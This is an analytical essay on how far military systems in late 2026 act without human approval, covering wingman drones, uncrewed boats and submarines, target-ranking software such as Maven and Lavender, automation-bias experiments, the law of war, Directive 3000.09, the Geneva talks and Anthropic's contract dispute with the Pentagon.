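A fighter pilot is too busy to fly a second aircraft by hand, so an uncrewed wingman has to do most of its own flying to be useful. The US Air Force is testing two such aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Both are jet-powered drones that will carry missiles alongside crewed fighters, at roughly a third of the price of an F-35A. The Air Force calls the combination a "human-machine team", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*.

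A person gives the drone a task, and its software works out how to fly it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force begins testing mission autonomy package for CCA prototypes* describes a test, announced in February 2026, in which the companies switched on the YFQ-42A's "autonomy mode" and an operator on the ground sent it commands. The same month, an F-22 pilot directed a stand-in drone through patrols and simulated engagements, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. By October, an F-22 pilot had controlled a real wingman drone, Anduril's FQ-44, from the cockpit for the first time, according to Trevithick's *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (2026).

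Research aircraft have gone further. In 2023, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard and no live weapons. The tests are good evidence that software can handle very demanding flying, but the person who set up each fight had told the software which aircraft was the opponent.

Pilots seem to get used to delegating the flying quickly. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that at first "they wanted to control every minute thing" the drones did, but later decided they didn't need to see some of the information (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). One person can't direct several aircraft without this kind of delegation. But Patriot crews also grew comfortable with their software, and pilots who stop checking how a drone flies may be less inclined to check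 the information it sends about a target.

Both American drones have fired missiles. In a test that became public in July 2026, the YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and its software received data on a target's position and movement. An operator told it to engage, and it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile "as instructed", according to an Anduril executive quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The target was simulated, so the test showed that the drone could carry out an order to shoot but not that it could recognise an enemy. The YFQ-42A fired the same kind of missile from its internal weapons bay in November, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026).

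Australia had already hit a physical target. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a wingman Boeing developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile at the Woomera test range, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025). The MQ-28 flew itself into position, but people chose the target. By Boeing's account, a crewed F/A-18F tracked it and the crew of an E-7A surveillance aircraft authorised the shot.

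The official description of the American wingmen is harder to interpret. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. It also quotes General Dale White as saying they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if the pilot picks an enemy aircraft and orders the shot, and the drone then manoeuvres, chooses the moment and launches.

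How much the drone decides depends on the parameters. If a pilot could name a block of sky instead of a particular aircraft, the drone would choose the target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The Air Force has promised not to allow that, and the July test followed the promise. But a later government could change that policy without building a different aircraft.

No combat unit has the American drones yet. The Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026. It wants at least 500 by 2032 and hopes to start fielding them before 2030. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reported a plan to let airmen experiment with them in summer 2026, and Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes four of them in their largest evaluations so far. Australia announced an order for six operational MQ-28s shortly after the Woomera test, but the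 test is evidence only of a working prototype.

Russia has flown a large wingman drone, the S-70 Okhotnik, over a battlefield. In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, most likely because its operators had lost control of it and wanted to keep Ukraine from capturing it. The incident shows why a wingman's behavior matters when its data link fails. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire should hold its fire and fly home, but it then contributes nothing to the fight while an enemy is jamming it.

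### Vessels beyond the reach of radio

Ukraine's Magura and Sea Baby drone boats have sunk or crippled several Russian warships, and Magura boats have also fired missiles at Russian aircraft. Operators steer the boats over satellite links and watch the target on video. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, boats heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea in 2022 lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. CSIS lists autonomy at sea and underwater among the main challenges Ukraine still faces.

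Navigation across open water is more advanced, because a ship has plenty of room and few obstacles. The US Navy's Sea Hunter, a 40-metre prototype, sailed from California to Hawaii and back around the start of 2019, with only brief visits by technicians from an escort ship. It had to avoid other vessels and keep to its route, but it was unarmed, so the voyage involved no decisions about using weapons.

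Delegating decisions to machines is much more tempting underwater, where communication is difficult. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged vessel communicates mainly by sound, which is slow, carries little data and may give away its position. A deep submarine can't send live video to an operator a thousand kilometres away. An armed, uncrewed submarine could come up to get approval for an attack, but it might lose its target or be seen. Otherwise, it can attack only targets that people chose before it left, unless it chooses targets itself.

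In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said that its underwater drone had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, although Russia denied any damage. Planners can identify a moored submarine before launch, as they can a refinery, so even if the drone travelled the whole way without contact with its operators, it would not have needed to search for a target.

The US Navy once fielded CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed, which entered service in 1979. It couldn't travel, but it listened for submarines and released the torpedo when it detected one that matched its criteria. The Navy has since worked on a successor called Hammerhead and on Orca, a large uncrewed submarine that could lay it. The combination is still in development. If both worked as planned, Orca would navigate by itself to lay Hammerhead, which would then attack without further human input. People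 would choose the area and the type of target but not the individual submarine.

### Why moving is easier to delegate than firing

Machines meant to work with people are far more independent in moving than in using force. Wingman drones fly themselves but wait for an order to shoot, and Sea Hunter crossed an ocean unarmed. Weapons that can fire without an order but don't navigate on their own are much older. Phalanx moves only with its ship, and CAPTOR stayed on the seabed. Software has therefore been able to fire weapons for decades, provided that nearly everything it might hit is a legitimate target.

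A robot that fights alongside soldiers has its own side all around it, so its commanders could not assume, as in the Chasiv Yar trial, that everyone in the area was an enemy. A robot with a machine gun in a trench assault would have to distinguish its own infantry from the enemy's when both are covered in mud, and notice who was wounded or surrendering. This makes a robot that fights alone easier to build than one that fights in a squad. Steering mistakes are also less serious than targeting mistakes, because a supply robot that takes a wrong turn may lose its cargo, while an armed robot that misidentifies a soldier may kill a comrade.

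Better self-driving will still put pressure on the rule that people approve each shot. A supply robot that can drive without a radio link is useful straight away, but if an armed robot drives out of radio range, nobody can approve its shots. Its commanders have to restore the link, give it a fixed target beforehand or let it choose its own. Driving is especially hard to separate from attacking for robots that explode on arrival, because driving to the target is most of the attack. Soldiers choose the target if they send one to a marked bunker, but not if they send it to search a trench.

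The table shows where each system stood in late 2026.

| System | Who or what steers it? | Who approves its strikes? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine's supply and evacuation robots** | An operator, remotely | No strikes | Routine use |
| **Ukraine's self-driving ground robots** | Software, on a route scanned beforehand in the Khartiia case | No strikes reported | First missions at the front |
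| **Ukraine's armed ground robots** | An operator, remotely | The operator at Lyptsi; very likely the operators at the captured position | Used in several assaults |
| **YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A (United States)** | Software, following a person's commands | A human operator, under Air Force policy | In testing, with production ordered |
| **MQ-28 (Australia)** | Software, following a person's commands | The crew of another aircraft, in the December 2025 test | Tested, with operational aircraft ordered |
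| **S-70 Okhotnik (Russia)** | Software and remote operators | Unknown | Prototype, lost over Ukraine in 2024 |
| **Magura and Sea Baby boats (Ukraine)** | An operator, by satellite link | The operator | Routine use |
| **Sea Hunter (United States)** | Software | No strikes | Unarmed prototype |
| **Orca with Hammerhead (United States)** | Software | Nobody for each target, once the weapon is laid and active | In development |

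## How much control remains when software proposes the targets?

In the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, software that finds and ranks targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this was ten times what was possible before. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, is a decision-support system, so a person stays in the loop, as with the wingman drones. But a fighter pilot who orders a drone to shoot has usually picked out the enemy aircraft, whereas an officer who approves one of Maven's targets may know little about it beyond what is on the screen.

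### From raw data to a ranked list

Suppose an army is looking for missile launchers. Its drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts produce far more data than analysts can review. Image-recognition software searches the pictures and marks objects that resemble a launcher. The system compares each object with the other data, such as radio signals from the same spot, and merges reports that seem to concern the same object. It then ranks the results and may suggest a weapon within range. An officer sees an entry with a location, some images and a rating, and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more information.

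Before the officer sees the list, other people have decided which data to include, what counts as a high priority, and how confident the software must be to list an object. If they lower the confidence threshold from 90 to 70 percent, the list gets longer and probably less accurate, and the officer may never learn of the change.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image recognition reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In older tests, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven has since taken on many other functions, and the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes it as combining hundreds of intelligence sources, with Anthropic's Claude as an additional "reasoning layer". A Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,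 2026) said that the number of users had doubled since January, to over 100,000. Maven is therefore in routine use, although most of those users probably never approve a strike.

Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that it now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and civilian reports sent through chatbots. It also keeps friendly drones out of one another's way and runs AI analysis on live video. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) lists Delta among the systems that give commanders recommendations. In a typical drone attack, a commander still decides whether to strike, and the pilot gets a fresh view of the target through the drone's camera. Usually nobody gets a comparable final view when a cruise missile is fired at a building from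 a list.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has used two systems of this kind in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) points analysts to buildings and other objects, while Lavender identifies people. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published testimony about Lavender from unnamed intelligence officers. According to a summary in Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and those with high scores became potential targets. One officer, quoted in an extract in Longreads (2024), says he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing.

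Israel's military rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the two systems select targets autonomously or that their use breaks international law.

| | Officers quoted in the press | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| **What is Lavender?** | A system that scores people by how many suspicious characteristics they match | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
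| **What does a listing mean?** | Up to 37,000 people were potential targets at one point | An entry cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target |
| **How often is it wrong?** | In about 10 percent of cases | No figure given; the military says its tools reduce errors |
| **How thorough is the review?** | Often about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target is a man | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an intelligence officer must approve the result |
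| **Who approves the strike?** | A person, often as a "rubber stamp" | An operational commander, after assessing each strike individually |

The error rate probably means that a tenth of the people on Lavender's list, or as many as 3,700, did not belong there. It can't mean that Lavender misclassified a tenth of everyone it scored, because Gaza has about two million people and the list would then have run to well over 100,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of ordinary office work.

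In both accounts, a person approved each strike, but the accounts differ on what that person did beforehand. The military mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did early in the war, so the accounts may conflict partly because some units ignored the rules. But the officers also said that the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without a thorough check. If so, the lack of thorough checks came from an order rather than individual carelessness.

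Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute Lavender's results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. This explanation appears in a footnote to a paper on another subject, so it doesn't settle the matter. If they are right, the decisive human choice is less the approval of each strike than the setting of the threshold, by which a commander adds thousands of names at once.

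The denial is weaker for Gospel, because the Israeli military itself says Gospel "suggests" objects for analysts to investigate. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), the Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen cites a former head of the military, who said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day in 2021, and that the military struck half of them. The other half may not have been struck because analysts reviewed the targets carefully, or only because there weren't enough aircraft.

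IDF officials told The Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that analysts would still need to understand how such a tool produces its correlations. I think some officers probably approved targets within seconds, since the testimony is specific and reflects badly on the people who gave it. I am much less certain how common this was. If the software recorded when each analyst opened a file and approved it, the military could find out from its own logs.

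### How many seconds does each target get?

The time available depends on how many people share the work. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 staff. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study's "ultimate goal" of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

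Suppose a cell of 20 reviewers works in two shifts of ten, and one commander must approve every target. In an hour, the reviewers on duty have 36,000 working seconds between them, and the commander has 3,600. Dividing each figure by the number of targets per hour gives the time available per target.

| Pace | Targets per hour | Seconds per target, ten reviewers | Seconds per target, one commander |
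|---|---|---|---|
| **13,000 targets in 38 days (the Iran campaign's average)** | 14 | 2,526 (42 minutes) | 253 |
| **1,000 targets in 24 hours (its first day)** | 42 | 864 (14 minutes) | 86 |
| **1,000 decisions an hour (the goal for Maven)** | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6 |

The first two paces in the table are real, but the staffing numbers are invented because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so reviewers would have had more time than the table suggests. They would have much less time for a launcher that is about to drive away. Some decisions in the last row would not be strikes.

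Even so, ten reviewers could have spent 14 minutes on each target at the pace of the war's first day. An army that allows only 20 seconds to approve each target has chosen to have too few reviewers or to strike too many targets, and the software's speed doesn't force that choice. The commander's workload is harder to reduce. An army can hire more analysts, but appointing ten commanders would defeat some of the purpose of having a single responsible one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who calls the time that operators have to review targets "exceedingly small".

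More review time might not have saved the girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which an American strike hit on the war's first day. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children; Iran's figure, in Al-Monitor (2026), is 168 children. The building had once belonged to a military complex. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings, and whether Maven proposed the school isn't publicly established. A reviewer who looks only at an outdated file will find it as convincing after 14 minutes as after 20 seconds, so a recent photograph of the playground would have helped more than extra time.

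### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The best recent evidence about soldiers comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

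In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. These figures understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct during practice against 52 percent for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. The gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

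The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when their AI adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6 percent when it was still in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which the paper treats as undue distrust of algorithms. I wouldn't read much into that number, because it appears to include people who already had the right answer. Such distrust can still kill people, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data from Aegis.

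Civilians deferred far more in two simulations of drone warfare described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants, 135 in the first experiment and 423 in the second, saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had marked one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile at it. Before their final decision, a robot gave an opinion that they didn't know was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their judgment in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

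Training may explain some of the difference between the cadets and these civilians, but their tasks also differed. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The people in the drone simulations had only a shaky memory to weigh against a robot that sounded confident, so it was fairly reasonable for them to defer. A reviewer with fresh video of a tank is in roughly the cadets' position, while the position of one who sees only that a man scored 83 out of 100 is closer to that of the people in the drone simulations.

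Research outside the military also suggests that automation bias depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged things they had no stake in. This is reassuring about targeting analysts, who are experts doing their own jobs, but they may also be exhausted and under pressure to approve a certain number of targets. RUSI suspects that these conditions contributed to shallow reviews in Gaza.

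If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, reviewers who accepted bad advice as often as the cadets did would approve about 8 of them, while reviewers who deferred as often as people in the first drone simulation would approve about 58. Neither number is a forecast. Both experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, but a targeting system usually shows its proposal first. A reviewer who first sees a box labelled "launcher" probably finds it harder to notice that the box contains a water truck. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the recommendation. This would be easy to build into targeting software but would use up some of the time the software saves.

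### Is the power to refuse enough?

There is a good case that a person who can refuse a recommendation still makes the decision. Simpson points out in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that a commander may reject, modify or adopt what the software recommends and remains accountable for the result. Commanders have always relied on recommendations they couldn't check in full. A general in 2003 did not personally re-examine the work of 2,000 targeting staff, but was still considered to be in command. Slow human review has also failed badly. Rosen, who worked at the White House during the Obama administration, says the American drone programme often killed civilians by mistake despite an elaborate process involving several agencies.

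However, replacing 2,000 people with 20 removes many chances for somebody to object. A junior analyst who knows that a building has become a school can say so only if that analyst reviews the target. Simpson adds that a commander can't easily tell whether a strange recommendation is brilliant or wrong. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a mistake, but it helped win the game. A commander who rejects every surprising recommendation gives up much of the software's advantage, but accepting one means approving something she doesn't understand.

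Refusing also gives her no control over what the software leaves out or draws to her attention. In 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The decision to attack was the commander's, since he could have refused, but without Maven he would probably not have been considering that vehicle.

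Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a human in the loop can be "ornamental". She sees agency as shared between people and software, which would make the software more of a medium than an instrument. One can accept her warning without accepting this theory. A commander who must approve every strike has authority over all of them, but she has control only to the extent that she would notice a bad proposal and stop it. An army could measure this by slipping known mistakes into the list, as airport-security managers do with images of fake weapons, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

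Armies could also check what happened after each strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that this matters more than whether a human or a machine decided. There is little public evidence. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. But he couldn't tell which strikes had used the software, because that information is classified, so the increase may have had other causes.

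### Should the software count as the weapon?

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that it is out of date to look for autonomy only in the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. If software combines the sensor data, picks the target and sends a drone to hit it, the software has selected and engaged the target, and the drone may be no more autonomous than an artillery shell.

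On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Bondar and Mande want the revised directive to cover software that proposes targets as well. They also want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, so they aren't trying to slow it down.

A test based on the munition alone would be easy to evade. A state could move target selection from the drone to a server and truthfully say that the drone does not select targets. The wording that governments adopted in Geneva in September 2026, about weapons and components "operating together", may already cover this case.

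However, the proposal affects today's systems less than it seems to. Maven and Lavender would fall outside the new definition as long as a person approves each strike, even if that takes only 20 seconds. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This far broader wording would cover Maven, but perhaps also the software that determines which unit gets ammunition first.

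The narrower version is the better definition because it still depends on whether a person intervenes. It would matter as soon as someone connected a system like Delta directly to armed drones and removed the commander's approval. But it can't fix a careless review, as Rosen's complaint about the campaign against autonomous weapons implies, because people were fully in the loop in Gaza. To address careless reviews, a rule would have to cover the review itself, including what evidence reviewers see besides the software's own and how many targets each reviewer may approve in an hour.

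## Why do armed forces keep people in the decision, and must they?

Anduril's Altius drones can recognise targets, track them and coordinate an attack as a group. But the American company's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, its operator decides whether to attack. Just Security cites the Altius as a weapon that could operate independently but that people reportedly use semi-autonomously. A manufacturer's interview is weak evidence of what happens in the field, but it matches the account of a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard. The developer said both armies there had weapons that could attack without a pilot but weren't using them widely.

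### What commanders would give up

Apart from law and ethics, soldiers have selfish reasons to want a person to approve each strike, most obviously that the weapon might kill them. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers, and each also drives vehicles captured from the other, so software that recognises a vehicle by its shape can't tell whose it is. An operator may know from the radio that a friendly company is pulling back along the road where the vehicle was detected. This information doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed, but a drone with no communications link can't receive it.

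The danger also depends on what else is in the search area. Suppose a drone attacks 95 percent of the enemy trucks it sees and mistakes 5 percent of other trucks for enemy ones (the numbers are invented). In an area with ten enemy trucks and ten others, about one strike in twenty would be wrong. With ten enemy trucks and 190 others, the same software would get half its strikes wrong. A commander who knows only the test scores can't tell how often the weapon will hit the wrong truck on a particular road.

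Enemies also try to fool weapons with decoys. In 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People chose those targets, so decoys evidently fool people too. But an operator who sees a "launcher" splinter instead of burning can warn other crews the same evening, while every drone with the same software will keep attacking similar decoys until someone updates that software.

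The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Armies benefit from this rule because soldiers who expect to be killed if they surrender have no reason to do so. Since 2022, Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone, which work only if someone is watching the drone's video. Software that recognises raised hands may miss a wounded man who can't raise his, or a soldier who has thrown away his rifle but is still running. Soldiers could also learn to raise their hands until the drone has passed and then go back to their guns. A human operator may be fooled by this too, but can keep watching the soldiers or send someone to take them prisoner.

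Commanders often want to leave a legitimate target alone. They may be waiting for a more valuable vehicle, following a courier to a headquarters, or expecting a ceasefire at noon. A drone that attacks the first thing matching its target profile takes these choices away from them, and most of these choices depend too much on the situation to program in advance.

### What pushes people out

Jamming, speed and a shortage of operators give armed forces reasons to reduce the human role, but they affect different parts of it. A pilot might spend twenty minutes flying a drone and ten seconds deciding whether to attack. An army short of pilots would gain most of what it needs by automating the flying and the search, since one person could then approve strikes for many drones. Jamming cuts off the approval itself, so a drone that finds its target only after losing its link has to attack without approval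 or not attack at all.

The pressure to take people out of the decision is therefore greatest when an army has too few pilots to fly each drone to a target and no link for approving targets the drones find themselves. A fibre-optic cable restores the link, but the drone still needs a pilot.

Speed matters most in defence, as with Phalanx. A truck on a supply road usually gives an operator time for a second look.

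Rivalry also pushes armed forces towards autonomy. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. France says it rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". Yet Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence ministry's AI agency expects autonomy to arrive on the battlefield "very quickly", according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

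### What the law of war requires of any attack

No general rule of the law of war requires a person to approve each strike. The main rules on attacks are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic principles as customary law. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. They must take all feasible precautions and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

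These duties fall on the people who plan and launch an attack, who don't have to see the target to meet them. Artillery crews have long fired at places they can't see. A commander could meet most of the duties with an off-the-loop weapon by knowing enough about the area beforehand, for instance that it contains only enemy vehicles and that this won't change during the half hour the weapon spends searching.

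The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet this way, because without a link nobody learns that the attack is going wrong. A lawyer could argue that the duty then never arises, since nothing became apparent to anyone, but that reading would reward an army for not looking. The duty to take feasible precautions limits this argument, because an army that could easily have sent a drone with a working video link would struggle to justify sending one without it.

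Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks existing law leaves a gap. He argues that once jamming has cut the link, liability depends only on what people did before launch, when they had seen a category of target but not the actual one. He acknowledges the opposing view that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does. His argument is stronger for criminal prosecutions, which generally require intent, than for the rules on attacks. Under those rules, someone who sends a weapon into an area without being able to predict what it will hit may already be launching an indiscriminate attack before any jamming occurs.

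### The American review and its exemptions

In addition to the law, a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described this standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the circumstances. The directive's engineering requirements are more specific. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

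Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give approval both times. The third is the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding.

| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode** | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | No |
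| **Supervised, defending crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack, with objects as targets** | A gun like Phalanx | No |
| **Supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles on operations, with objects as targets** | A gun on a robot boat that shoots at incoming drones | No |
| **Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against objects** | A jammer that picks out enemy radars | No |
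| **Any other autonomous weapon** | A drone that searches for tanks, or any weapon that selects people | Yes |

If the United States had built the Chasiv Yar quadcopters, they would have needed the review, but the directive would not have banned them. The policy allows a weapon that passes the review, even if it targets people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Under a law described by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

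Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how much the review has prevented. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon with the relevant features or any such weapon had received a waiver. If nobody had proposed one, the review may still have had an effect, because a programme manager can avoid it by having an operator approve each strike.

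Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US military doesn't currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It knows of no reports to the contrary, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon. That may accurately describe American practice, but the directive's text doesn't go that far.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He treats the directive partly as a way to protect soldiers from their own side's weapons,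 a protection that would have helped the Patriot crews' victims.

A written policy also works only if people follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on AI projects, including target-recognition systems. Officials acknowledged that such projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, so this isn't evidence that anyone skipped the senior review.

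### Ukraine's stated limit

Ukraine's stated policy is stricter than the American one, but reports of it differ. The defence ministry says a person makes the final decision on every target, while the ban that Tom's Hardware describes covers only *human* targets. Under that narrower ban, an interceptor like Octopus could attack Russian drones without approval.

If the accounts of the Chasiv Yar trial and the tests in Crimea are right, the government also makes exceptions to its policy. The policy looks more like a restriction Ukraine will lift when it trusts the software than a permanent moral commitment.

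### What the Geneva conference decided

Before the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Even firm support from all 98 probably wouldn't have been enough, because the convention works by consensus and any one member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

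The compromise gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, binding or not, which goes slightly further than its previous task of formulating "elements" of one. The compromise also misses the deadline of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

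Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use such weapons, although it might still discourage companies and allies from supplying the parts.

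### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says that the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

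The phrase "any lawful use" is broad, because no American statute banned autonomous weapons when the dispute began and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, which is a policy. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore accepts whatever the next version of the directive allows. Anthropic's objection, at least as its chief executive Dario Amodei put it, was about reliability. AFP quotes him as saying that frontier AI systems today "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". That objection would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough, so it is much weaker than the claim that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

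The government is concerned that a company could restrict or change a tool that soldiers depend on. The June memorandum bars vendors from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026).

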